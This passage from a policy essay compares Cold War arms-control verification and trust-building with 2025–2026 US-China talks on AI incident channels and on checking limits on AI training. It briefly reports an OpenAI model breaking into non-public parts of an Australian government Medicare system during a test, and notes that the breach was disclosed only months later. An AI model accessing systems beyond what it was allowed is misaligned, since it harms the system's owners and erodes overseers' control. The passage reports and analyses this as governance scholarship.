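The 1972 summit also produced an agreement on a joint space flight. In July 1975, an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz in orbit, and the two crews shook hands on television. Engineers had spent three years designing a docking system together, and the crews had trained in each other's countries.

The flight was the best-known symbol of détente, the relaxation of tension that had begun around 1970. *Trust, but Verify*, a collection of historical essays, says détente created limited trust, which made progress on arms control easier. But by the end of 1979, détente had collapsed. The governments had quarrelled over Soviet and Cuban involvement in Angola and Ethiopia, and over new Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, the second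 missile treaty, and the Senate never ratified it.

Apollo-Soyuz showed that Soviet engineers were competent and that their government would keep a promise when doing so brought prestige. Neither fact helped Washington judge what Moscow would do in Africa or Afghanistan.

### From Helsinki to on-site inspection

The agreements on military exercises in Europe look more like a series of growing commitments. In the Helsinki Final Act of August 1975, 35 states agreed to give three weeks' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. Inviting foreign observers was voluntary. The Stockholm agreement of September 1986 doubled the notice to six weeks and lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops. It also made observers compulsory at larger exercises and required each state to accept up to three inspections a year on its territory.

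Agreeing to mandatory inspections was a major concession by Moscow, which had long treated inspection on its soil as a cover for spying. Eleven years of notices about manoeuvres probably do not explain it, because Soviet policy on inspectors hardly moved for most of that time. Mikhail Gorbachev changed the policy after he took power in 1985, against the opposition of the general staff, the defence ministry and the secret police. Wheeler and colleagues report that the chief of the general staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, repeatedly accused the Soviet negotiator at Stockholm of treason.

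The Stockholm agreement is more likely to have prepared the way for what followed. In June 1987, nine months after accepting foreign inspectors at military exercises, the Soviet Union accepted them at nuclear missile plants and depots. A government that has admitted foreign inspectors once has settled whether to allow them in principle and learned something about the consequences. This looks like transfer, but the Soviet military had considered the first step dangerous, not low-stakes. The Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests, took place in 1988, after the two leaders had signed the missile treaty.

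### What changed American minds about Gorbachev

Kydd used his model of costly signals to argue that Gorbachev reassured the West by taking steps that an aggressive Soviet leader would not have taken. The order of events supports much of this argument.

| Date | Soviet act | What it cost Moscow | American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1985 | Halt to nuclear tests | Little, since Moscow could resume at any time and did in 1987 | Refused to join |
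| January 1986 | Proposal to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000 | Nothing unless others agreed | Rejected |
| 1987 | Concessions leading to the INF Treaty | More missiles destroyed than the United States, and inspectors on Soviet soil | Reagan and Shultz began to revise their views |
| First half of 1988 | Start of withdrawal from Afghanistan | Probable loss of an allied government | Helped persuade Reagan and Shultz |
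| Mid-1988 | Proposals for contested elections and independent courts | Part of the Communist Party's control | Helped persuade Reagan and Shultz |
| December 1988 | Announcement of cuts of 500,000 troops | Much of the Soviet capacity for a surprise attack in Europe | Estimates of Soviet military strength unchanged until late 1989 |

The first two acts required little sacrifice and persuaded few people in Washington. In December 1985, four months into the testing halt, Reagan said that Gorbachev was still dedicated to traditional Soviet goals. According to Yarhi-Milo, Reagan continued to see Soviet intentions as expansionist until mid-1987.

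The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 was much more demanding. It eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, a total of 2,692 by the count in Brookings (2016). The Soviet Union gave up nearly four times as many warheads as the United States, according to *The INF Treaty*. Yarhi-Milo calls Gorbachev's acceptance of the American terms a major reason Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, began to change their minds.

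The Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan then did more to build trust. Since 1968 Moscow had claimed the right to use force to keep communist governments in power, and Shultz explained that a withdrawal would break this principle of "never letting go". The political reforms that Gorbachev proposed a few months later convinced many officials that the changes in the Soviet Union would be hard to reverse.

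Other parts of the evidence fit Kydd's model less well. Reagan repeatedly said that his meetings with Gorbachev had persuaded him, though a deceiver could easily have held such meetings too. He was also impressed when the Soviet Union began issuing exit permits to people whose names he had privately given Gorbachev. He called such acts "real deeds", although letting a few families emigrate was a minor matter for a superpower. A small act may be more persuasive when the observer has personally asked for it and can see whether it is done. But these permits came in late 1987, when Gorbachev was also making large concessions on missiles, so it is unclear what small gestures would have achieved alone.

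Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary until November 1987, wrote in 1990 that Gorbachev had given Reagan exactly the treaty he wanted, but that neither the treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant Moscow had given up its aggressive aims. The intelligence agencies believed that the treaty left the Soviet ability to wage nuclear war intact. These views support Rosato's argument, in *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, that the two sides went on mistrusting each other in these years, but the views of Reagan and Shultz do not fit it easily. Their confidence did not pass automatically to their successors, and the Bush administration began in 1989 with a review of policy towards the Soviet Union that lasted several months.

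It is doubtful that trust made the treaty possible, even for Reagan. In November 1981, when he thought Moscow was bent on world domination, he had already proposed eliminating Soviet and American intermediate-range missiles. He therefore accepted no risk in 1987 that he would have refused six years earlier. Granieri, in *It's Only Easy in Retrospect*, sees the treaty as a natural culmination of Reagan's military build-up. On the American side, the hard bargain seems to have produced trust instead of depending on it. Shultz may have expected this, since Kieninger says he treated arms control itself as a continuous exercise in building confidence.

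### Why earlier concessions failed

If acts that required sacrifice persuaded Americans in 1987 and 1988, similar acts might have persuaded them much earlier. The political scientist Deborah Welch Larson argues that the superpowers missed many chances to control the arms race because neither trusted the other. In *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* (1997), she counts a chance as missed if there was at least one agreement that both sides would have preferred to none. Her book *Anatomy of Mistrust* examines five possible turning points, beginning with the two years after Stalin's death in 1953.

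Bowen's study of nine Soviet attempts at reassurance lends her some support. He judges that American policymakers misread four of them, including a disarmament proposal of May 1955, the withdrawal from Austria under that month's peace treaty, and the 1956 troop cut that Dulles attributed to economic need. The Austrian case is hard to reconcile with the theory of costly signals, because Soviet troops gave up territory they had held for ten years and Eisenhower had publicly named an Austrian treaty as a test of Soviet sincerity.

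In Bowen's explanation, officials believe a rival leader who risks his own position, for example by defying his generals. They find a concession less convincing if it burdens the country but not the leader. Gorbachev's quarrels with his military fit this explanation well, as does the weak effect of technical cooperation, which seldom endangers anyone's career.

To show that the superpowers missed an agreement, Larson, unlike Kydd, has to establish that both would have preferred it and kept it, which is difficult because the Soviet records are incomplete. Some of the distrust may have been justified. The two accounts are still compatible, since Larson describes what mistrust prevented and Kydd describes what was needed to reduce it. If Larson is right about the 1950s, both governments were in a stag hunt without knowing it, and they would hardly have learned this from an exchange of scientists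 when they had not learned it from a military withdrawal.

### Why Gorbachev took the risk

Gorbachev gave up more than Reagan did, so the Soviet side is the better place to look for trust that made a hard bargain possible. Wheeler and colleagues argue that Gorbachev came to trust Reagan personally, and that there would have been no INF Treaty without this trust. They treat a willingness to become vulnerable as evidence of trust, and distinguish two risks that Gorbachev accepted. Reagan might have meant to exploit Gorbachev's concessions, or he might have been sincere but unable to deliver, since he had less than two years left in office, had lost the Senate and was caught up in the Iran-Contra scandal.

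By their account, trust began to form at the Geneva summit of November 1985, where Reagan and Gorbachev promised not to seek military superiority. It grew at Reykjavik in October 1986, although they reached no agreement there because Reagan would not give up testing his planned missile shield. Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev recalled that Gorbachev never again spoke of Reagan in private as he had before. Four months after Reykjavik, Gorbachev stopped insisting that a deal on intermediate-range missiles include limits on the shield. In the following months, he accepted inspections and agreed to remove the missiles from Asia as well as Europe.

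Washington gave little in return, but it did not take advantage of him. Abraham Sofaer, Shultz's legal adviser, described three rules the administration followed. It would not try to undermine the Soviet system, it would keep negotiating on arms despite other quarrels, and it would not boast in public about Soviet concessions. This restraint required little sacrifice, and Sofaer thought it increased Soviet trust.

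Much of the evidence for this account comes from memoirs and later interviews, which can make events look better than they were. In his memoirs, Gorbachev calls his April 1987 meeting with Shultz a milestone, but in his report to the Politburo at the time, he complained that Shultz had brought nothing new and was too close to the arms industry. He still made two more major concessions within three months, so he either trusted Reagan in spite of Shultz or had other reasons to continue.

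One such reason is that the Soviet Union could tolerate the risk. It kept thousands of long-range nuclear weapons, and Chernyaev listed the belief that nobody would attack the country among Gorbachev's motives. A leader who believed that had little to fear from scrapping one class of missiles, whether or not he trusted Reagan. Wheeler and colleagues answer that vulnerability depends on perception and that Soviet commanders saw the concessions as dangerous, but the commanders' fear does not show that Gorbachev shared it.

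The main alternative explanation is economic decline, advocated by Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) among others. On this view, the Soviet Union could no longer sustain the arms race, and almost any leader would have had to retreat. Wheeler and colleagues accept that Gorbachev could not have won support at home without the economic crisis, but they deny that it dictated his choices, because his closest rivals for the leadership in 1985 would probably have continued the confrontation. Suri (2024), in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, similarly thinks a persuasive account must include both the leaders and the economic forces.

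*Power, interests and trust* (Forsberg 1999) compares two of Gorbachev's decisions. In 1990, he let Germany unite inside NATO, one of the largest concessions of the Cold War. But he refused to return the Kurile Islands to Japan, although less was at stake and a settlement promised large economic rewards. The Soviet Union was equally weak in both cases, and Germany was no stronger than Japan. Forsberg attributes the difference to the trust Gorbachev had developed with West German leaders.

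The comparison shows that weakness alone did not decide what Moscow gave up, but it is less convincing as evidence that trust mattered. The East German state was collapsing, and Moscow could have stopped unification only by risking war, whereas it could keep the Kuriles by doing nothing.

If personal trust did matter, it grew out of summits, which are less risky than arms cuts. This is the best historical support for the idea that low-stakes contact can change beliefs. But at the summits, the two men who could decide on missiles were talking about missiles. Naval officers and space engineers had been meeting for more than a decade by then, and their meetings seem to have done little to change either leader's mind.

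### American and Chinese military channels

The United States and China signed a maritime consultation agreement in January 1998. It set up regular meetings between their armed forces on safety at sea but, unlike the American-Soviet agreement, contained no rules on how ships and aircraft should behave when they encountered each other. The two governments added non-binding rules for such encounters in 2014.

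The agreement did little in the first serious emergency. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. In the first hours after the collision, senior Chinese officials did not return the American ambassador's calls.

The two defence ministries agreed on a telephone link in 2008, but China has withheld such contacts when relations were bad. In August 2022 it cancelled the maritime consultations, along with other military talks, in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives. On 4 February 2023, American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe.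 Beijing refused, and later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

In 1983, during one of the worst periods of the Cold War, the Soviet navy answered an American protest. It may have done so partly because Soviet officers valued the naval agreement for their own standing, and because the two fleets operated near each other around the world. Chinese officials, by contrast, have long suspected that safety rules make it easier for American forces to operate close to China's coast. A government that wants those forces to leave has less reason to make their presence safer, and may even see some risk of collision as useful. Preventing accidents is then no longer a shared aim, and the easy agreement is itself part of the security dispute.

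Consultation also did not settle the two sides' doubts about each other's aims. Yarhi-Milo cites a 2012 report, published 14 years after the maritime agreement, that called mutual distrust of long-term intentions a central concern in the relationship. Chinese officials at the time described American policy as a "sophisticated ploy to frustrate China's growth".

The maritime consultations resumed in April 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to restore military contacts the previous November, so the channel reopened after relations between the two leaders had improved.

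## What small agreements can supply besides trust

Cooperation on easy issues can give two governments tools and contacts that make a hard bargain possible, even if neither comes to think better of the other. A treaty that follows years of technical work may therefore result more from those tools and contacts than from any change in belief.

### How inspection lowers the trust threshold

Inspection reduces what a state can expect to lose if its rival cheats, so the state needs less trust to sign an agreement. Suppose a state gains 1 from an arms limit that both sides keep and loses 9 if the other side cheats undetected. It should sign only if it is at least 90% sure the other side will comply. If inspectors sometimes catch cheating early enough for the state to withdraw unharmed, it can sign with less than 90% confidence.

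| How often inspectors catch cheating in time | Expected loss if the rival cheats | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 9 | 0.90 |
| Half the time | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 99% of the time | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Inspections that miss half of all cheating barely help, but if they catch 90% of it, a government can sign even when it thinks the other side is only 50% likely to comply.

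Inspections may also deter cheating. Suppose an untrustworthy state values mutual cooperation at 3, successful cheating at 4 and getting caught by inspectors at 1. It does better by cheating only if the chance of getting caught is below a third. If successful cheating would bring a lasting advantage worth 12, that threshold rises to about 82%. A rival that complies for fear of getting caught has not shown that it is trustworthy.

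### Measuring nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they were observing it, but the United States did not ratify it until 1990. Several senators doubted that American scientists could measure Soviet tests accurately enough.

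The scientists estimated each test's yield from the seismic waves it produced. As van der Vink and Paine (1993) explain in *The Politics of Verification*, the estimates for Soviet tests were too high because they used a formula based on Nevada tests. Hot rock deep under the Nevada site weakens the waves, so an explosion of the same size produces a stronger signal at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. The formula had also given an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska in 1965.

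In 1977 a US Air Force review panel accepted that the formula needed correcting, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating the size of Soviet tests. Between 1981 and 1990, Washington repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations, taking the remaining error about rock as evidence of bad faith. With the best correction, the measurements were consistent with full Soviet compliance.

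Seismologists from rival countries were already working together on such problems. According to Console's *The GSE Story*, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976 to study how countries could jointly detect and identify seismic events. The group kept working when relations were at their worst, and unanimously adopted the *Third Report to the Conference on Disarmament* (1984) the year after Moscow walked out of the arms control talks.

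The group also designed and tested worldwide monitoring systems, and *GSETT 3* (1994) describes its plans for a third global trial. By then, governments were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Ringdal (1996) judged seismic monitoring the most developed of the four technologies proposed for checking the ban, largely thanks to the group. Countries began signing the treaty in September 1996, twenty years after the seismologists started. Their work made a ban easier to check, although governments wanted one for other reasons.

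### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration preferred an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. In 1987, specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva, and the two sides agreed to try out their methods on one explosion in each country.

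The first test took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. CORRTEX, the method Washington had promoted as more reliable, put the yield at about 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent violation of the treaty's limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140. American officials insisted that the test was within the limit, which was plausible because CORRTEX readings could be off by 30%.

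On 14 September, both sides measured a Soviet explosion at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The United States refused to publish the yield, although van der Vink and Paine report that the Soviet Union had given permission. A White House statement from that day, preserved by the Reagan Library, said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and nonintrusive, and should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use.

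In February 1990, the American report on Soviet compliance dropped the charge of "likely" violations. The Senate approved the treaty that September, with new rules for checking it, and ratification followed on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) attributes this to the experiment's success.

Some participants thought the personal contact mattered more than the measurements. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, as saying the main result was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists. Evgeny Avrorin, another Soviet participant, recalled an American at Semipalatinsk saying he could no longer imagine the two countries starting a war. These memories are good evidence that the scientists trusted each other, but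 the scientists did not decide whether to accept limits.

Ratification also didn't expose either country to much new risk. The treaty took effect almost two years after it was signed, and the Americans used that time to test large new warheads. They assumed the Soviets had done the same. Both countries then observed the limit for 14 years. Meanwhile, more accurate missiles had made very large warheads less important.

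Van der Vink and Paine go further and argue that the dispute over measurement was partly a pretext. The Reagan and Bush administrations opposed further limits on testing, and CORRTEX could not help enforce a complete ban, because it works only when technicians know in advance where an explosion will be. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that opponents of a ban saw this limitation as an advantage. In 1987, the White House also rejected a proposal from members of Congress for 12 seismic stations in the Soviet Union, while complaining that seismologists had no data from there. An American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had already set up three stations around the Soviet test site by agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

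The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted seismic estimates that could be wrong by a factor of two. They reasoned that they would detect sustained cheating and that a single oversized test would bring little military advantage. Measurement error was also unlikely to hide a large violation, since a 300-kiloton test had only about a one-in-forty chance of registering as 150 kilotons or less. In the 1980s, officials presented the same uncertainty as a reason to reject the treaty. More accurate instruments reduce the trust an agreement requires, but a government that does not want the agreement can always demand greater accuracy.

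### Shared ideas about nuclear weapons

Experts can also give rivals a common understanding of what makes them safe. Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation*, first published in 1992, credits American experts with a key role in creating the shared international understanding of nuclear arms control. He calls them an epistemic community, meaning a network of specialists who share a theory of how something works and want policy to follow it. Nobody had experienced a nuclear war between two nuclear powers, so leaders depended on such theories.

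The American strategists and scientists who worked out this theory around 1960 argued that two enemies would both be safer if neither could destroy the other's missiles in a surprise attack. Missile defences could make war more likely, because a state that felt protected might be tempted to strike first. Some of them advised the Kennedy administration, and some discussed their ideas with Soviet scientists at private conferences. At a summit in June 1967, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued against missile defences, but the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected his argument. Five years later, Moscow signed the treaty limiting such defences.

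To accept this theory, Soviet leaders had to believe that defences were dangerous whoever built them, but they did not have to think the Americans were well-meaning. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, even two trustworthy states can fail to cooperate if they cannot be sure they see the military situation the same way. Years of discussion among experts could reduce that problem.

It is harder to show that the discussions changed Soviet policy. By 1972, the United States was building its own missile defences, and Moscow had good reason to stop a race it might lose. The experts may have persuaded Soviet leaders, or may only have supplied the terms for a treaty those leaders already wanted.

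### When safety help needs trust

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines when states share nuclear safety technology with rivals. His best-known case is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for the lock with the Soviet Union. Each side gained if the other's weapons were harder to misuse, so the United States had reason to share the designs without trusting Soviet intentions. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

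Ding argues that more complex safety technology is harder to share because experts have to pass on practical knowledge in person and may reveal how their own weapons work. They therefore need to trust each other not to exploit what they learn. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began exchanges in the 1990s, but the United States did not share its locks, which had become much more complex. The exchanges ended later that decade amid accusations of Chinese nuclear espionage. American and Russian weapons scientists, by contrast, worked together extensively in the 1990s, and Avrorin called the 1988 experiment key to all their later collaborations.

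In this case, easy contact did build trust that harder cooperation needed. But the harder cooperation was technical help, and the trust was between specialists who worried about leaks. A government can be confident that a foreign scientist will be discreet and still expect that scientist's government to break an arms limit.

Such contacts also depend on political relations. In 2016 the United States and China opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Experts from the two countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

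RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the history of the nuclear locks to AI. It recommends early contact between experts because later cooperation may depend on it. But it warns that helping China make AI safer could also make China's AI more capable, and therefore suggests that discussing risk management or incident reporting may be safer than technical work.

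### Which AI research rivals could share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) look more closely at this danger in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* For each of four areas, they ask whether joint work would advance the most powerful AI systems generally, help the rival catch up or pull ahead, expose other national secrets, or give someone an opening to do harm, such as planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

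| Area | Why some of the work may be safe | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for verifying claims about AI systems | They can be limited to confirming what a developer has already declared | Details of chips and of security at data centres |
| Shared protocols, including incident standards | They mostly write down what both sides already know | Sensitive practices, if the protocols go into detail on national security |
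| Shared research infrastructure | General software for running tests reveals little | Tools and computing power that a rival could use to build stronger systems |
| Evaluations of AI systems | Tests for false or biased answers involve few secrets | Techniques for getting the best performance out of a model |

Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on evaluations. Evaluations are riskier because testers looking for dangerous abilities try to get the most out of a model, and the same techniques can improve a rival's models. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved performance on many tasks. A good test for a dangerous ability also lets a developer who wants that ability measure progress towards it. These risks apply to any exchange between the United States and China on AI testing.

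The four criteria cover only the dangers of cooperating, and Bucknall and colleagues leave the benefits to later research. Protocols are low-risk because neither side has to disclose much, but for the same reason, agreeing on them reveals little about either side's intentions. Research on verification is more promising because it could reduce the trust needed for a development limit, even if neither side's opinion of the other changed.

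### Checking limits on AI training

Most proposals for checking a development limit focus on computing power, because training the largest AI systems takes huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres that are hard to hide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out how governments could build up such checks. At first, companies would notify their own government before a large training run and report how they use their biggest data centres. An international agency could later audit those reports and inspect the sites. A registry would give each advanced chip a number, and random audits would confirm where it was.

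One proposed check sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip fails to respond in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. Researchers have also proposed building security features into the chips, and methods for confirming that a developer trained a model on the data it declared.

Bucknall and colleagues say that hardware methods for checking computing use were at an early stage in 2025 and would probably have to withstand physical tampering. The two superpowers tested their instruments on real explosions in 1988, but no government has tested these methods against a rival determined to cheat. Nobody therefore knows whether they would catch half of all cheating or nearly all of it, and the trust threshold is very different in those two cases.

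The approach also assumes that more powerful systems need more computing power. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or ways of spreading training over many sites, would weaken the approach. Algorithms have improved quickly since he wrote, so a fixed limit on computing power would soon allow much more capable systems than its negotiators intended.

### The secrets that inspectors see

Inspection may itself require trust, because inspectors can learn things that help their government in a conflict. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this risk often keeps states from agreeing on arms limits. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state.

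In the earlier example, inspections that caught 90% of cheating lowered the trust threshold from 0.90 to 0.47. Suppose they also exposed secrets that an untrustworthy rival could use to do 3 units of harm. The expected loss from facing such a rival would rise from 0.9 to 3.9, and the threshold from 0.47 to 0.80. If the harm were 8.1 units, the inspections would not lower the threshold at all.

Even verification equipment can be sensitive. In 1979, American negotiators proposed placing a US seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk. The Soviet Union accepted a few months later, but by then it had intervened in Afghanistan, and the United States decided that its new controls on technology exports ruled out sending the instruments.

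The main reply is that negotiators can restrict what inspectors learn. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The aircraft could carry only certified sensors with a fixed resolution, and the observed country could inspect them before take-off. The coded challenges to AI chips follow the same principle. Some proposed hardware checks would also work without revealing the chips' design.

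In joint development, a rival could also hide a flaw in the tools that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Each government could then rely on its own experts' examination of the tools rather than on the other side's honesty, though the experts might still miss a well-hidden flaw.

These methods work best at sites governments have declared. CORRTEX could measure an announced explosion but could not find a secret one, and an inspector at a declared data centre cannot tell whether there is another. A chip registry and satellite images could help find undeclared data centres as long as dangerous systems require enormous ones. If smaller ones become sufficient, governments will have to accept more intrusive searches or rely more on trust.

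## American and Chinese agreements on AI up to December 2026

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to set up an incident channel for warning each other of serious accidents or misbehaviour involving AI. They had not agreed to count chips, admit inspectors to data centres or limit how powerful an AI system either country may build. The published agreements total only a few sentences, so most of the detail comes from officials' speeches and interviews.

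### Statements before 2026

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England in November 2023. The signatories recognised that the most advanced AI systems could cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate, but accepted no binding obligations. In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first government talks devoted to AI. The Americans complained about China's misuse of the technology, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

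### AI joins the trade talks

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, beginning in Beijing in May. During that summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful AI models. He also said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China, and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of that lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The protocol does not appear in China's list of outcomes from the next summit, and it is unclear what became of it.

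The weekend before that summit, the two countries' economic teams met in New York for their eighth round of trade consultations. They also held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent focused on creating an incident channel, and American officials announced the plan before the leaders met, as Kelly and colleagues note. Because the same officials were handling tariffs and AI, a breakdown in the trade talks could interrupt the AI talks too.

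Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. Early on 24 September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. He added that the Department of Justice was a sufficient guardrail, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). At the White House that day, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

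### Two accounts of the September agreement

The White House published its account of what the leaders had agreed as a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own as a numbered list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). AI is seventh on the Chinese list, between drug enforcement and the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The table compares the Chinese wording with the American wording quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

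| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject of the talks | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel covers | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The two accounts nearly match, except on the name of the technology. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese list includes no such agreement, and Chinese officials kept saying "AI". In November, the official Chinese news report on the next summit used "super intelligence" only when paraphrasing Trump.

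Trump uses the term for AI in general because he dislikes the word "artificial". Researchers usually reserve it for systems far more capable than any human, which nobody has yet built. The difference is harmless if both governments mean AI in general, but an official who took "SI incidents" in the researchers' sense could decide that an accident with today's models did not need reporting.

The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, although a military incident involving AI could fall under both. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) found no major breakthrough at the summit. It quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who thought the new working-level contacts were meant to make stability less dependent on the two leaders.

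In the following days, the governments described their aims differently. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that a ministry spokesman said on 28 September that China would keep talking to Washington but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Trump had agreed to talks and warnings, but the next day he ruled out joint rules. He said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI at all, because it would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* quotes him as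 saying of the American lead, "I want to keep it that way".

### Plans for the November dialogue

A Chinese official involved in the negotiations said that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to discuss specifics in November. The remark appears in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article on the November agenda by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster. The article suggests that the two sides should first agree on how to grade AI risks, including what counts as a major risk and what model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. It suggests that they should then agree on incident reporting and bring more countries into the discussion.

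Bessent gave an American view of the agenda in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and practices for keeping humans in command of the technology. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should also prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, but warned that both countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

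Exchanging test methods would not oblige anyone to use them. Under an executive order that Trump signed in June, the US government asks developers to submit their most advanced models for review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, but even this review is voluntary. The government could therefore hardly promise China that every powerful American model would undergo a particular test.

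It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. The governments had announced no separate date for it by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described it as scheduled for November in a Caixin commentary on what the two countries should discuss next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). There appears to be no public report of a separate session or of any document from one. Officials may have met privately, or they may count their talks at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue.

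### How the incident channel would work

Bessent said either government should be able to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. Neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would trigger an alert, or what a government should do when it receives one. Berkowitz raised the question of triggers the day after the September summit ended, and EconoTimes reported more than seven weeks later that it was still unanswered.

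The two sides may also want different kinds of channel. Bessent described a way to send warnings but did not mention any duty to send them. The Yuyuan Tantian article, which may or may not reflect official policy, argues for binding rules on which incidents each side must report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if it does not.

The channel could carry several messages a year or almost none, depending on which incidents triggered one. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government system for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a report by Information Age. A channel covering every model break-in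 to an outside system would have carried a message about this incident, but one limited to incidents that threaten China or the United States would not. Washington can also pass on only what American companies tell it, and in this case an allied government waited about three months to be told.

Without agreed triggers and responses, a warning might not calm anyone. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche points out that a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network during a test, Beijing would have to decide whether to believe an American message calling it an accident. The two governments have not said what evidence should accompany such a message.

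There is no public report that either government has sent an alert. The channel may not be working yet, because in September the two governments announced only that they would establish it, and in November Bessent was still describing it as a plan. Calls on military hotlines between the two countries have often gone unanswered over the years, which is a reason to wait until the channel is first used before judging it.

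### Human involvement in military decisions

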